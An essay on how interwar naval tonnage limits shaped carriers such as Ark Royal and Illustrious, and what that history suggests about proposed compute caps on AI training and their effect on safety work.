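# Warship tonnage limits, dropped armour, and what they suggest about compute caps for AI

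## What the naval treaties and the AI rules measure

Between the two world wars, the main naval powers limited the weight of their warships by treaty, and some of the ships they built under those treaties had thin armour, or none, in places where an enemy was likely to hit them. Several groups now want a similar limit on the computation used to train an artificial intelligence (AI) system. Did the weight limit lead designers to cut protection, and would a limit on computation lead AI developers to cut safety measures?

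The naval limits began with a conference that opened in Washington in November 1921. According to Naval Gazing's *The Washington Naval Treaty* (2018), the United States was talking about building a fleet larger than Britain's, Japan had a programme of eight new battleships and eight new battlecruisers, and Britain, which would once have outbuilt them both, was nearly bankrupt. France and Italy also attended. On 6 February 1922 the five powers signed a treaty that stopped most battleship building for ten years, scrapped many older ships and limited the size of new ones. Further treaties, signed in London in 1930 and 1936, revised the rules.

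All three treaties measured ships by displacement, the weight of water a floating ship pushes aside, which equals the ship's own weight. Displacement was given in long tons of 2,240 pounds.

### Why the negotiators counted tons

A navy's strength depends on many things, including its guns, armour, speed, crews and bases, but the negotiators needed one number. Before the conference, Charles Evans Hughes, the American Secretary of State, asked his navy for a "yardstick" (Braisted 1991, *On the General Board of the Navy*). The General Board, a committee of senior officers, treated capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) as the ultimate measure of naval power. Hughes kept the measure and cut the Board's figures roughly in half. In his opening speech, he told the delegates that his naval experts thought capital-ship tonnage was a fair measure of the relative strength of navies (Harding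 and Hughes 1921, *Conference on the Limitation of Armament*). Smaller vessels could then be allowed in proportion.

Tonnage is a rough measure of a warship's fighting power because bigger guns, thicker armour and stronger engines all add weight, as does the larger hull needed to carry them. But two ships of equal displacement can divide that weight very differently among guns, armour and engines, and a tonnage limit leaves the division to the designer.

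Another advantage of tonnage was that foreigners could check it, at least roughly. Battleships are "easy to define and hard to hide", as a commentator at 19FortyFive puts it. The Washington Treaty required each power to tell the others the standard displacement, waterline length, beam and mean draught of every new capital ship and carrier, once when work began and again on completion. Those dimensions largely determine the volume of hull under water, so a naval architect in another country could judge whether the declared tonnage was plausible. But Naval Gazing estimates that a navy could hide an excess of perhaps 30 per cent by reporting a false draught.

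The naval powers did once try to build a more refined measure than total tonnage. In the late 1920s the Americans wanted large cruisers with 8-inch guns and the British wanted many small ones with 6-inch guns, so a plain total in tons suited neither side's idea of parity. In April 1929 the American ambassador Hugh Gibson proposed "equivalent tonnage", which would adjust each cruiser's tons for its age and guns. Admiral Hilary Jones, the US Navy's authority on arms limitation, supplied values. He rated a 6-inch gun at 0.96 of an 8-inch gun and thought a cruiser kept 60 per cent of its worth at the end of a twenty-year life. The General Board said 50 per cent. A 10,000-ton cruiser of that age would have counted as 6,000 tons by Jones's estimate and 5,000 by the Board's. The Americans kept their values secret from the British, who had not yet offered a figure of their own.

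According to Braisted, the Board concluded that tonnage by category was the most dependable measure and that a formula mixing tonnage, age and gun calibre was the least desirable, because its weights were subjective. By February 1930 the new Secretary of State, Henry Stimson, was speaking of the yardstick's "futility". The treaty signed that spring still rated each ship by its unadjusted tonnage, more because rival governments could agree on that figure than because it was accurate.

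Even that agreement needed a careful definition. The official British text, *Treaty between the British Empire, France, Italy, Japan and the United States* (His Majesty's Stationery Office, 1924), defines standard displacement as the displacement of a ship that is complete, manned and equipped for sea, with her ammunition and stores but without fuel or reserve boiler water. The Americans, who had the Pacific to cross, did not want the fuel for long voyages to count against their allowance. Ships already in service kept the rating their own navy had given them. This caused trouble in 1927, when British delegates at Geneva disclosed that they had rated their capital ships in "legend" tons, an older national measure, and that the true total was about 604,000. The Americans had thought they were getting a ratio of 5:5:3 between Britain, the United States and Japan, but the actual ratio was closer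 to 6:5:3.

### The carrier rules

The Washington Treaty limited each capital ship to 35,000 tons and 16-inch guns. It also capped each navy's total capital-ship tonnage, at 525,000 tons each for the United States and the British Empire, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy. Some modern summaries, including *The Washington Naval Treaty* (Somogyi and Blanton, 2022), give 500,000 and 300,000 for the three largest navies, but Article IV has the higher figures. The treaty limited other warships to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns but did not limit their number.

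Aircraft carriers were too big for the 10,000-ton class and had their own rules. They were limited to 27,000 tons, except that each navy could build two of up to 33,000 tons if it stayed within its total carrier tonnage. To save money, it could build these two by converting capital ships that would otherwise be scrapped. Carrier guns could be no larger than 8 inches. A carrier with any gun larger than 6 inches could mount at most ten guns, or eight if the ship was over 27,000 tons, not counting anti-aircraft guns and guns of 5 inches or less. According to Naval Gazing, the gun limits were meant to stop anyone from building a battleship with a flight deck and calling it a carrier.

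The 1930 *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, reproduced on the naval reference site NavWeaps, kept the 27,000-ton limit and the totals but changed the definition of a carrier. The Washington rules had not counted carriers of 10,000 tons or less as carriers. The 1930 treaty did, and it barred them from mounting guns above 6.1 inches.

Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would not renew the naval treaties, and its delegates walked out of the new London talks on 15 January 1936. An article from the U.S. Naval Institute treats the walkout as the end of the treaty era. The United States, France and Britain, with several of the dominions and India, still signed a new treaty. Article 5 of the *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*, as reproduced by NavWeaps, reduced the maximum for a carrier to 23,000 tons and its largest gun to 6.1 inches. The treaty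 no longer limited the total tonnage of each fleet.

| Treaty | Largest carrier | Carrier total for each navy | Largest gun on a carrier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington, 1922 | 27,000 tons; two ships of up to 33,000 | US and British Empire 135,000 tons each; Japan 81,000; France and Italy 60,000 each | 8 in |
| London, 1930 | Unchanged | Unchanged | 8 in; 6.1 in on ships of 10,000 tons or less |
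| Second London, 1936 | 23,000 tons | None | 6.1 in |

The 23,000-ton limit comes from the 1936 treaty, though writers often attribute it to the Washington Treaty. It therefore did not bind the British carrier Ark Royal, the best-known example of a treaty-era ship without an armoured flight deck. Britain laid her down in 1935, when the law in force allowed her 27,000 tons, and Article 10 of the 1936 treaty let ships already under construction keep their status even if they exceeded the new limits. If a lower figure shaped her design, it was one that Britain expected or preferred.

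Limits on a single ship and limits on a whole fleet affect ship design differently. The British total of 135,000 tons allowed exactly five carriers of 27,000 tons. A navy that wanted a sixth had to make all of them smaller, or some of them much smaller, so designers could be under pressure to cut a ship's weight even when it was well below the legal maximum for a single ship. Under the 1936 rules, saving a ton on one carrier did not free a ton for another.

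### Counting the operations in a training run

Developers make a modern AI model by training it. A computer adjusts billions of numbers inside the model, called parameters, until the model predicts its training data well, and further training then shapes how it behaves. Each step of arithmetic is a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and the total over the whole process is the model's training compute. The totals are so large that people give them as powers of ten. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP is ten times the size of one of 10²⁵. (FLOP/s, with the stroke, is a speed: operations per second.)

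Regulators would rather measure what a model can do, much as Hughes's delegates would rather have measured fighting power. But the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to halt the race to superhuman AI, argues in *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* that nobody can establish a model's capabilities until the model exists, and by then it may be too late to contain. Regulators can set a compute limit in advance, and inspectors can enforce it before the model exists.

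The developer knows the figure in advance too, because it chooses the model's size and the amount of training text before the run begins. For the usual kind of language model, engineers estimate training compute at about six floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter for each token (a word or a piece of one) of training text. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of text therefore needs about 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³, or 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. An outsider who knows how many chips were used, how fast they are and how long they ran can put an upper bound on the total, roughly as a foreign naval attaché could for a ship's tonnage from its length, beam and draught.

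The remaining reason is that capability has risen with compute. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a legal article, defends thresholds on the grounds that more compute has meant better performance, and better performance brings more potential for harm, so the compute figure identifies the models that deserve reporting duties and tests. This relation is weakening, as Ansari (2026) argues in *Beyond Training*, because developers increasingly gain capability by using more compute after training, when a model runs.

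There is a dispute over what to count as compute, similar to the one over legend tons. According to *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), experts disagree over whether to count only the initial training on text or also post-training (the later stages, which include most safety training) and the compute that runs the finished model. This choice matters as much for a compute limit as the treatment of fuel did for a tonnage limit, because it determines which work uses up the allowance.

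### Thresholds in law, caps on paper

A compute threshold is a number of FLOP above which a developer takes on legal duties, though exceeding it is lawful. The same number could instead be set as a compute cap, which nobody may exceed.

The laws in force set compute thresholds that trigger obligations. Under the European Union's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk, and its developer owes extra obligations. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the transparency of frontier AI developers, sets its threshold at 10²⁶. A US executive order, since revoked, used the same figure to trigger reports to the federal government. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written by experts who advised the state's governor before SB 53 became law, called thresholds "often imperfect but necessary"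 and said the state should be able to change both the number and what it counts. None of these rules forbids a training run of any size. A European developer whose safety training would take a model past 10²⁵ FLOP can proceed and take on the extra obligations, an option that a designer with a 27,000-ton ship did not have.

The caps are proposals. An early one, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023), would start with a ban above 10²⁴ FLOP and regulation above 10²¹, and the parties would review the ban at least once a year. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, July 2026), by two researchers at the Existential Risk Observatory, compares eight later proposals for international agreements. Four deal only with verification and leave the compute threshold open. The other four, all from 2025, are a plan for a "pause button" on AI by Al Ramiah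 and colleagues; *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a full draft treaty by Scher and colleagues; *A Narrow Path*, by Miotti and other co-authors; and *Keep the Future Human*, by Anthony Aguirre.

| Proposal | Ban on training above | Ban on computing speed above | Licence or monitoring above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP | None | None |
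| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP; 10²³ FLOP for post-training | None | 10²² FLOP, or 16 H100 chips |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10¹⁹ FLOP/s | 10²⁵ FLOP, or 10¹⁷ FLOP/s |
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁰ FLOP/s | 10²⁵ FLOP, or 10¹⁸ FLOP/s |

(The H100 is a widely used AI chip made by Nvidia. Koopmanschap and Barten call the bans "strict thresholds" and the lower lines "regulated thresholds"; in the terms used here the bans are caps.)

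The thresholds in proposed training bans differ by a factor of a thousand, which suggests that the idea is still unsettled. The strictest proposal would forbid training runs a tenth the size of those the EU only regulates. Al Ramiah and colleagues would ban training at the same threshold where the EU presumes risk, so the number alone is not enough to tell which kind of rule someone means.

Two of the proposals also limit computing speed, and in one of them, *A Narrow Path*, the speed limit is tighter than the limit on total compute. A machine working at 10²⁰ FLOP/s would reach 10²⁷ FLOP in 10⁷ seconds, or 116 days, which is a plausible length for a training run. At 10¹⁹ FLOP/s the same total would take more than three years, so a developer under the rules of *A Narrow Path* would probably stop training before reaching the limit on total compute.

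The most interesting entry for safety work is the separate ban on post-training above 10²³ FLOP. Scher and colleagues mean it to apply to models that already exist when the agreement takes effect, so that nobody can keep improving them without limit. But developers do much of their safety training at that same stage, and regulators can't distinguish the two purposes by counting operations. A version of the draft's training provisions, published as *Article IV* on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would let the agency in charge make exceptions for particular runs above 10²⁴ FLOP under its own oversight.

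All of these numbers would probably have to come down over time. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that better algorithms reduce the compute that a dangerous capability requires, so a cap has to fall to keep covering the same capability. The carrier limit also fell, from 27,000 tons to 23,000, but only once in fourteen years.

### The Washington Treaty in the AI debate

Advocates of an AI agreement have mostly taken their precedents from nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. Miotti and Wasil borrowed principles from the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993. The naval treaties are cited less prominently. Scher and colleagues cite the Washington Treaty, which named the ships to be scrapped, as a model of how specific an agreement can be about the hardware it covers. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) lists it in its references alongside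 the nuclear arms treaties of 1972, 1991 and 2010.

Opponents have made more of the naval precedent. The R Street Institute, an American free-market think tank, used it as a warning in *AI Dialogue with China*, published before a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi. The paper says the treaty seemed to work for about a decade, but then Japan left, and the remaining countries found that they had organised their navies around limits their rival no longer accepted. It argues that an AI agreement would be worse because cheating would be easier and "there is no equivalent of naval tonnage in the AI domain."

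That last claim rests on the argument that nobody can count a model's parameters in a way that matches its capability. This is true enough, but all four proposals count operations instead of parameters. Developers already have to count operations to know whether European and Californian law applies to them. Compute looks rather like tonnage, an imperfect measure that rivals could still agree to write down.

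The worry about cheating is better supported, because AI chips are easier to hide than the battleships of the 1920s were. Koopmanschap and Barten find that satellites can reliably identify a data centre that draws more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100 chips. The cooling equipment of a data centre that draws a tenth as much is hard to tell from that of a hospital or supermarket, and a hundred chips fit in a 12-metre container. Of the 20.2 million advanced AI chips in the world, the research group Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million to the companies that own them, which leaves about a fifth untraced.

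Japan's history fits the warning less neatly. The Washington Treaty required two years' notice, so Japan's departure was public and slow, and the limits formally ran until the end of 1936. By Somogyi and Blanton's figures, the two large carriers Japan laid down in 1937 and 1938 were 25,000 tons each, which the old limit on a single ship would have allowed. If the treaty had still applied, only its limit of 81,000 tons on Japan's total carrier tonnage could have prevented them.

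*Five Arms Control Lessons* (Costlow 2022), which was written with nuclear weapons in mind and does not mention AI, makes a different criticism. It argues that a limit in one area tends to move the competition into another. Once Britain and Japan could not build more battleships, they put their effort into cruisers, and Japanese designers came to lead the world in heavy ones. Those navies could turn to other types of ship, but a designer working within one hull of fixed weight had to trade guns, engines, aircraft and armour against one another. Only fuel did not count towards the treaty's weight limit.

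## Why Ark Royal was built without an armoured flight deck

Ark Royal's designers had 22,000 tons to divide in this way in 1934. The Royal Navy already had six carriers, but only the small Hermes had been built as one. The others were converted from a liner, a Chilean battleship and three light battlecruisers. Alan Payne (1978), in *HMS Illustrious*, recalls that his father, who ran the Admiralty's carrier section during the battlecruiser conversions, could not imagine a less satisfactory way to produce a carrier. Ark Royal's designers did not have to work around an old hull, so the way they divided her weight is a fair guide to what the Admiralty wanted most.

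The Admiralty first planned a new carrier in 1923 but put it off when money ran short. Arthur Johns, who as Director of Naval Construction was the navy's chief designer, returned to the idea in 1930, and the government paid for the ship in its 1934 programme. W.A.D. Forbes was the constructor in charge of the design. Johns's preliminary plan, *Ark Royal (1937)*, dates from November 1934 and has alterations in pencil. Cammell Laird laid the keel at Birkenhead on 16 September 1935.

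### What the ship had to carry

The design put aircraft capacity first. Payne, who saw the plans before the Admiralty awarded the contract, found the planned total of 72 aircraft incredible. Carrying that many required two hangars, one above the other. *Ark Royal class*, a page on a reference site about the U-boat war, gives the upper hangar as 568 feet long and the lower as 452, both 60 feet wide and 16 feet high. Johns also expected arrester wires to stop aircraft soon after landing and catapults to launch them in a short distance, leaving more of the flight deck free for parking and preparing others. Because aircraft grew larger while the ship was being built, she carried 50 to 60 in service.

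The Admiralty also wanted Ark Royal to reach 30 knots. A carrier has to turn into the wind whenever aircraft take off or land, which often means steaming away from the rest of the fleet and then catching up. Speed was also her main defence against enemy ships with heavy guns. Reaching 30 knots required engines of 102,000 horsepower, driving three propellers. On trials in May 1938, she made 31.2 knots with almost a full load on board.

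Ark Royal's sixteen 4.5-inch guns could fire at ships or aircraft, though the designers intended them mainly for use against aircraft. They first put the turrets low on the hull, then moved them up to just below the flight deck, which gave the guns a wider field of fire but raised the ship's centre of gravity.

The last requirement was that Ark Royal fit the dry docks at Gibraltar and Malta, which fixed the length of her keel. The designers got an 800-foot flight deck by letting it overhang the keel by 118 feet. They could not lengthen the hull to make room for a second hangar, so they built upwards, which put the flight deck 56 feet above the water even when the ship was fully loaded.

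Cost also limited the design. Cammell Laird priced the hull at £1,496,250 and the main machinery at about £500,000, and the estimate for the whole ship was over £3 million. The navy had never ordered anything more expensive except battleships.

### Where the armour went

*Ark Royal* still had substantial protection, nearly all of it low in the ship. The thicknesses below come from Navypedia's *Ark Royal fleet aircraft carrier* and from *Ark Royal class*.

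| Part of the ship | Protection | What it covered |
|---|---|---|
| Sides | 4.5-inch belt | About 45 per cent of the length at the waterline |
| Deck under the hangars | 3.5 inches | Engines, boilers, magazines, aircraft fuel and steering gear |
| Cross bulkheads | 2.5 to 3 inches | The ends of the armoured area |
| Below water | Layered compartments and a 1.5-inch bulkhead | The sides, against a torpedo |
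| Flight deck | 0.75-inch structural steel | No armour |

A bomb could therefore go through the flight deck and explode in a hangar full of aircraft. The 3.5-inch deck was there to keep it out of the boiler rooms and magazines below. The designers were protecting the ship's ability to float and steam, and accepted that one bomb might end her ability to fly aircraft. An Admiralty drawing, Royal Museums Greenwich's *Aircraft Carrier 1934 (H.M.S. "Ark Royal", 1938) Armour & Protection*, has plans of the armour at the lower hangar deck, the upper deck and the lower deck, and the catalogue lists none at the flight deck. (The upper deck was part of the hull, some way below the flight deck.)

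In 1939 Sir Stanley Goodall, who had succeeded Johns, read a paper on the ship to the Institution of Naval Architects. A newspaper summary of it, *The Ark Royal* (1939), credits her with "a heavy armoured deck". This must be the 3.5-inch deck over the machinery, not the flight deck.

Though unarmoured, Ark Royal's flight deck was a strong part of the hull's structure. A ship in waves bends like a beam, and most of the load falls on the top and bottom. In many carriers the flight deck was a light platform built on top of the hull, but in Ark Royal it was the top of the beam, so it needed 0.75 inches of strong steel from end to end. The plating and the closed sides of the hangars would have stopped some splinters, but nobody expected them to stop a bomb.

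Below the waterline, the designers put three layers of compartments along each side, with the middle layer filled with liquid and the other two left empty. An explosion would wreck the outer compartment, and the liquid would absorb the blast before it reached the 1.5-inch bulkhead, which stood 13 feet 4½ inches in from the side amidships. They designed the system to withstand a 750-pound charge, though Navypedia gives 380 kilograms, or about 840 pounds. Tests during construction showed that the bulkhead's stiffeners had to change.

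To stay within the tonnage limit, the builders also welded about 65 per cent of the hull. Riveted plates have to overlap or have a separate strip of metal covering the joint, and the extra steel adds up along miles of seams. Welded plates can be joined edge to edge. In his paper, Goodall put the saving at 500 tons, a little over 2 per cent of the ship's standard displacement. Welding saved this weight without reducing the ship's guns, speed or aircraft.

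### A limit that Britain chose for itself

Accounts of the ship differ on which tonnage limit the designers had in mind. Some give 23,000 tons, the maximum in the 1936 treaty, but the diplomatic record suggests it was 22,000.

In July 1932, during the disarmament talks at Geneva, the British government proposed cutting the largest permitted carrier from 27,000 tons to 22,000, with guns of no more than 6.1 inches (Hansard, 1932). The total carrier tonnage allowed to each of the two largest navies would have fallen from 135,000 to 110,000, again exactly enough for five ships of the maximum size. The government explained that a navy with worldwide duties could not manage with fewer ships, so the savings had to come from making each one smaller. The Americans were not pleased with the plan as a whole. A passage in the diplomatic papers published by the State Department's Office of the Historian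 gives the same figures and calls the naval part "really dreadful".

Britain was still asking for 22,000 tons three and a half years later. *Naval Conference* (1936), a report in New Zealand's *Nelson Evening Mail*, records that Lord Eyres-Monsell, the minister in charge of the navy, proposed that figure to the London conference on 29 January 1936. The delegates settled on 23,000 tons that March, six months after Ark Royal was laid down. The Admiralty had already committed itself to 22,000. On the day Cammell Laird laid the ship's keel, the Admiralty told the German naval attaché in London that her standard displacement would be 22,000 tons, according to a document from the attaché's files in Warshipsresearch's *Characteristics of British aircraft carrier HMS Ark Royal* (2025). Payne gives the same account of the figures and remarks that the designers could have done a lot with the other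 thousand tons.

So the limit that shaped Ark Royal was Britain's own figure of 22,000 tons, 5,000 below the legal maximum. Britain was asking its rivals to accept that figure, and probably kept to it because laying down a 27,000-ton carrier would have weakened its case.

The cap on total carrier tonnage does not explain the figure either. The Admiralty told the Germans that Ark Royal was a replacement for Argus, the converted liner. Britain's other carriers came to about 101,000 tons, so a 27,000-ton ship would have fitted under the 135,000-ton cap with about 7,000 tons to spare. But Britain also had older carriers to replace, and the 1932 proposal shows how much it cared about the number of carriers it had.

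### What an armoured deck would have weighed

Ark Royal is usually said to have lacked an armoured flight deck because the armour's weight would have put her over the expected tonnage limit and reduced her endurance and stability. A rough calculation supports each of these claims, up to a point.

Steel plate weighs about 41 pounds per square foot for each inch of thickness. The roof of the upper hangar measured 568 feet by 60, or about 34,000 square feet, so three inches of armour over it would have weighed about 1,860 tons. If it had replaced the 0.75-inch plating already there, the armour would have added about 1,400 tons, not counting any for the hangar sides. That would have put a 22,000-ton ship over a limit of either 22,000 or 23,000 tons. The weight saved by welding would have offset about a third of the increase.

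Height made the weight more harmful. A ship's resistance to capsizing depends on how far her centre of gravity lies below a point called the metacentre, and in a large warship the distance is usually only a few feet. If Ark Royal's centre of gravity was close to the waterline, 1,400 tons of armour placed 56 feet above it would have raised the centre of gravity of the loaded ship by

1,400 × 56 ÷ (27,720 + 1,400) ≈ 2.7 feet,

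where 27,720 tons is her displacement with full fuel and stores. No designer would have given up that much stability without widening the hull.

An armoured flight deck could also have shortened Ark Royal's range. The treaties did not count fuel towards a ship's tonnage, but the hull still had to float it, so keeping the loaded ship at the same draught would have meant carrying one ton less oil for each ton of armour. Navypedia lists her with 4,620 tons of oil and a range of 10,300 nautical miles at 16 knots. Removing 1,400 tons of oil would have cut that range by about 30 per cent, to about 7,200 miles, in a ship that the Admiralty intended for the Far East.

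But all of these objections assume a hull of the same size. A larger hull would have more beam to restore stability and more volume to carry the oil. It would also need more structure and more power, so the ship would grow by more than the weight of the armour. If this growth had doubled the added weight to 2,800 tons, the carrier would have come to just under 25,000 tons. It would have been somewhat slower or more expensive than Ark Royal, but legal in 1934. It is therefore hard to argue that the Washington Treaty ruled out the armour, though Britain's own lower tonnage figure and the cost of a bigger ship both helped to keep it out.

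The 72 aircraft mattered at least as much. With one hangar instead of two, the flight deck would have been lower, its armour would have done less harm to stability, and the weight of a whole hangar would have been free for other uses. But the Admiralty of the early 1930s expected its most serious war to be with Japan, in open ocean and far from most land-based bombers, where a large air group would be very valuable. The designers also had weight available for deck armour, and they used it for a 3.5-inch deck over the boilers and magazines. If that deck ran the full width of the ship for the length of the belt, it weighed a little over 1,900 tons, about as much as a 3-inch roof over the upper hangar.

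Indirect evidence suggests that nobody worked out an armoured version of Ark Royal. Payne writes that in 1936 the naval staff had no stated requirements for an armoured carrier because nobody had thought one possible on 23,000 tons. When the Admiralty then asked for one, the job went to Forbes, who had been in charge of Ark Royal. Forbes told Payne in a letter that he had to work through several designs before one came out at that weight. If an armoured scheme had been finished in 1934, he would have had somewhere to start, and the staff would presumably have known about it. The designers most likely dismissed the armoured deck early, without finding out how large a ship it needed. The armoured carriers that followed, at about the same tonnage, suggest that they dismissed it too soon.

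### One torpedo

On the afternoon of 13 November 1941, Ark Royal was returning to Gibraltar at 22 knots after flying off aircraft for Malta when a torpedo from the German submarine U-81 hit her. The torpedo was running deep and exploded under the bottom on the starboard side, below the bridge and inboard of the layered compartments meant to absorb the blast. The Board of Enquiry, quoted in the Admiralty's *H.M. Ships Damaged or Sunk by Enemy Action* (1952), estimated that the hole was about 150 feet by 30.

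The ship heeled 10 degrees at once. Water got into the main switchboard room and the telephone exchange, and the ship lost its lights, electric power and telephones, although the explosion had done no major damage to the machinery. The telegraphs from the bridge to the engine control room had jammed, so the captain, Loben Maund, had to send a runner with the order to stop. By the time the engines stopped, the heel had reached 17 degrees and the ship's movement through the water had torn the hole wider.

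Maund knew that the carriers Courageous and Glorious had sunk quickly, with heavy loss of life, and ordered most of the crew off. Organised damage control began only 49 minutes after the hit. Water spread through hatches that men had left open as they climbed from the lower decks.

Ark Royal stayed afloat for more than fourteen hours. The crew reduced the heel to 14 degrees by flooding compartments on the other side. A destroyer came alongside with pumps and electric power, and the crew raised steam in the port boiler and got the lights on again. Then the starboard engine room slowly filled and the heel increased. Water entered the uptakes, the ducts that carry smoke from the boilers to the funnel, and started a fire in the casing of the port boiler. The men there had to leave, and the power failed permanently. All her generators ran on steam, and a description quoted in Simner's *The Sinking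 of HMS Ark Royal* explains that the crew could not get electricity without steam or steam without electricity, "and there was no diesel generator". One man out of nearly 1,500 died. The ship capsized soon after six the next morning, and *One Casualty*, a newspaper report of the Admiralty's announcement, places her only 25 miles from Gibraltar.

The Admiralty drew eight lessons. Damage-control crews needed better training. Uptakes and fan intakes should run higher where practical, the switchboard and telephone exchange should be less exposed to flooding, and a flooded switchboard should not be able to throw the wrong switches in the main electrical circuit. All large ships needed diesel generators. Crews should run the machinery in independent units, the bridge should have a telephone to the engine room with its own power supply, and crews should flood the opposite side whenever the heel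 reached 6 degrees. None of the lessons concerned armour or displacement. A separate committee under the judge Sir Alfred Bucknill called the lack of backup power a major design failure, and criticised an undivided space above the boiler rooms that let water spread across the whole width of the ship. A court martial found Maund guilty on two counts of negligence, for failing to keep proper damage-control parties on board and failing to have the ship ready to deal with damage.

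The tonnage limit may have contributed to this, since designers who were counting every ton may have been glad to leave out the weight of diesel generators. But a few generators are a small item in 22,000 tons, and they might not have been enough by themselves, because the first blackout came from the flooded switchboard. Courageous also lost all her electric power when torpedoes hit her in September 1939, and her hull dated from the First World War, before any treaty. The writer Matthew Wright, in a 2018 article for the naval history site Navy General Board, describes a similar failure in the battleship Prince of Wales, which was more than 50 percent larger than Ark Royal and sank four weeks after her. The Admiralty had identified weaknesses in the electrical design of that class in 1938, but left them alone because it needed the ships in service. British designers seem to have been slow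 to see how much a modern warship depended on electricity, whatever her tonnage.

Wright also notes that Ark Royal had the same underwater protection as Prince of Wales. The Admiralty had developed it through full-scale tests and considered it good enough for a 35,000-ton battleship. It guarded the sides, but the torpedo that hit Ark Royal on 13 November went underneath.

Of Ark Royal's design faults, the uptakes, which carried smoke from the boilers to the funnel, are the most likely to be linked to the tonnage limit. The funnel was on the starboard side and the two hangars sat above the boilers, so the uptakes had to cross the ship low down, under the hangars, and a list to starboard brought them closer to the water. A larger hull, or one with a single hangar, would have given the designers more height to work with. But the link is indirect, because the second hangar was there to carry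 more aircraft, and the navy corrected the faults in later carriers of about the same treaty tonnage.

An armoured flight deck could not have protected Ark Royal from the torpedo that exploded under her keel. If its weight had reduced her stability, she might have capsized sooner. She had not needed the armour before then. The Admiralty record lists no earlier damage to her, and the best-known near miss, a 1,000-kilogram bomb in September 1939, fell about 100 feet off her bow. According to the same record, the enemy sank seven British carriers during the war, five with torpedoes, one with bombs and one with gunfire. Carriers survived serious damage from bombs in ten cases and from torpedoes in three, so armour overhead mainly affected how long a carrier could keep flying her aircraft.

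## Illustrious: similar tonnage with an armoured deck

In April 1937, nineteen months after Cammell Laird laid Ark Royal's keel, the Admiralty ordered Illustrious, a carrier with 3 inches of armour on her flight deck. She had 4,941 tons of armour, about 1,500 of them in that deck. Her design displacement was the 23,000 tons that the 1936 treaty allowed, only 1,000 more than Ark Royal's. Her actual displacement was 207 tons higher, which Payne thinks remarkably close given the radar and other equipment that the navy added in wartime.

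The two carriers in the 1936 programme would ordinarily have been improved Ark Royals. Britain was rearming, and the Admiralty's designers were so busy that a new type would have taken them about two years. But Admiral Sir Reginald Henderson, who as Controller was responsible for the navy's shipbuilding, refused to repeat the older design. He had commanded the carrier Furious in the 1920s and all the navy's carriers in the early 1930s. Forbes recalled in his letter to Payne that Henderson asked him for a flight deck that would keep out 500-pound bombs and hangar sides as well armoured as a cruiser of the time. "Most of the rest he left to me," Forbes wrote. The two men met alone every Friday afternoon for about two months, and the Board of Admiralty approved the sketch design within another month.

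The Admiralty had chosen a large air group for Ark Royal and left its flight deck without armour. For Illustrious, according to Forbes, Henderson decided on the armour first, and the air group had to fit in the remaining space and weight.

### How Forbes found the weight

Forbes called the structural use of the armour "one of the main secrets" of the design. Shipbuilders often laid armour on top of ordinary plating, which carried the loads on the hull, so the armour added weight but no structural strength. In Ark Royal's flight deck, 0.75-inch steel carried those loads. In Illustrious, the 3-inch armour carried them with no second layer underneath, and its riveted joints were strong enough to pass the load from plate to plate.

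We can estimate the saving from the size of the hangar, which measured about 458 feet by 62 feet. Plating 0.75 inches thick over that area would have weighed nearly 400 tons. The same calculation gives about 1,550 tons for the 3-inch armour, close to the recorded figure.

The armour covered only the 62 per cent of the flight deck that lay over the hangar. Together with 4.5-inch sides and ends, it made the hangar an armoured box. Forward and aft of the box the deck was 1.5-inch structural steel, and the two aircraft lifts, one at each end, had no armour. The roof of the box could also provide some of the protection that Ark Royal got from the heavy deck under her hangars, since a bomb had to pass through the roof before reaching the engines. So only part of the 1,500 tons was added weight, and the rest was armour that Forbes had moved upwards.

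Moving it upwards made the ship less stable, and Forbes dealt with this by leaving out one of Ark Royal's two hangars. That brought the flight deck down by some 22 feet, from about 60 feet above the water (56 when Ark Royal was fully loaded) to 38. If the centre of gravity was again close to the waterline, the deck armour raised it by

1,500 × 38 ÷ 28,620 ≈ 2.0 feet,

where 28,620 tons is the displacement of Illustrious with full fuel and stores. At a height of 60 feet the same armour would have raised it by 3.1 feet. Leaving out a hangar also removed the weight of its walls and floor and of the aircraft inside.

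Illustrious had the same number of 4.5-inch guns as Ark Royal and about the same speed, 30½ knots, but was some 56 feet shorter. Almost everything she gave up had to do with aircraft.

### How many aircraft the armour cost

The original stowage plans for Illustrious show places for 33 aircraft, though many accounts give 36. Ark Royal was designed for 72, so the loss was about half. In service the gap was smaller. Lieutenant Commander Steadman Treller, an American observer aboard Illustrious's sister ship Formidable in April 1941, reported that Ark Royal operated 54 aircraft and Formidable 36. That is a third fewer, although Treller concluded that the British had given up almost 50 per cent of their capacity. *USS Midway the USN armoured flight deck aircraft carrier*, an online history of the American debate over deck armour, reprints his report.

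Comparisons with American carriers need more care, because the two navies counted aircraft differently. The British counted the working aircraft that fitted in the hangar. The Americans also counted those they kept permanently on the flight deck, and sometimes dismantled spares hanging from the hangar roof. *Were the armoured carriers worthwhile*, a defence of the British ships, gives the example of Yorktown, which had 53 operational aircraft at the Battle of the Coral Sea in May 1942. A review after the battle allotted her 88, of which 66 were to be operational. The British planned to keep many of their spares on a separate support carrier, Unicorn, which would also do repairs for a group of three armoured carriers.

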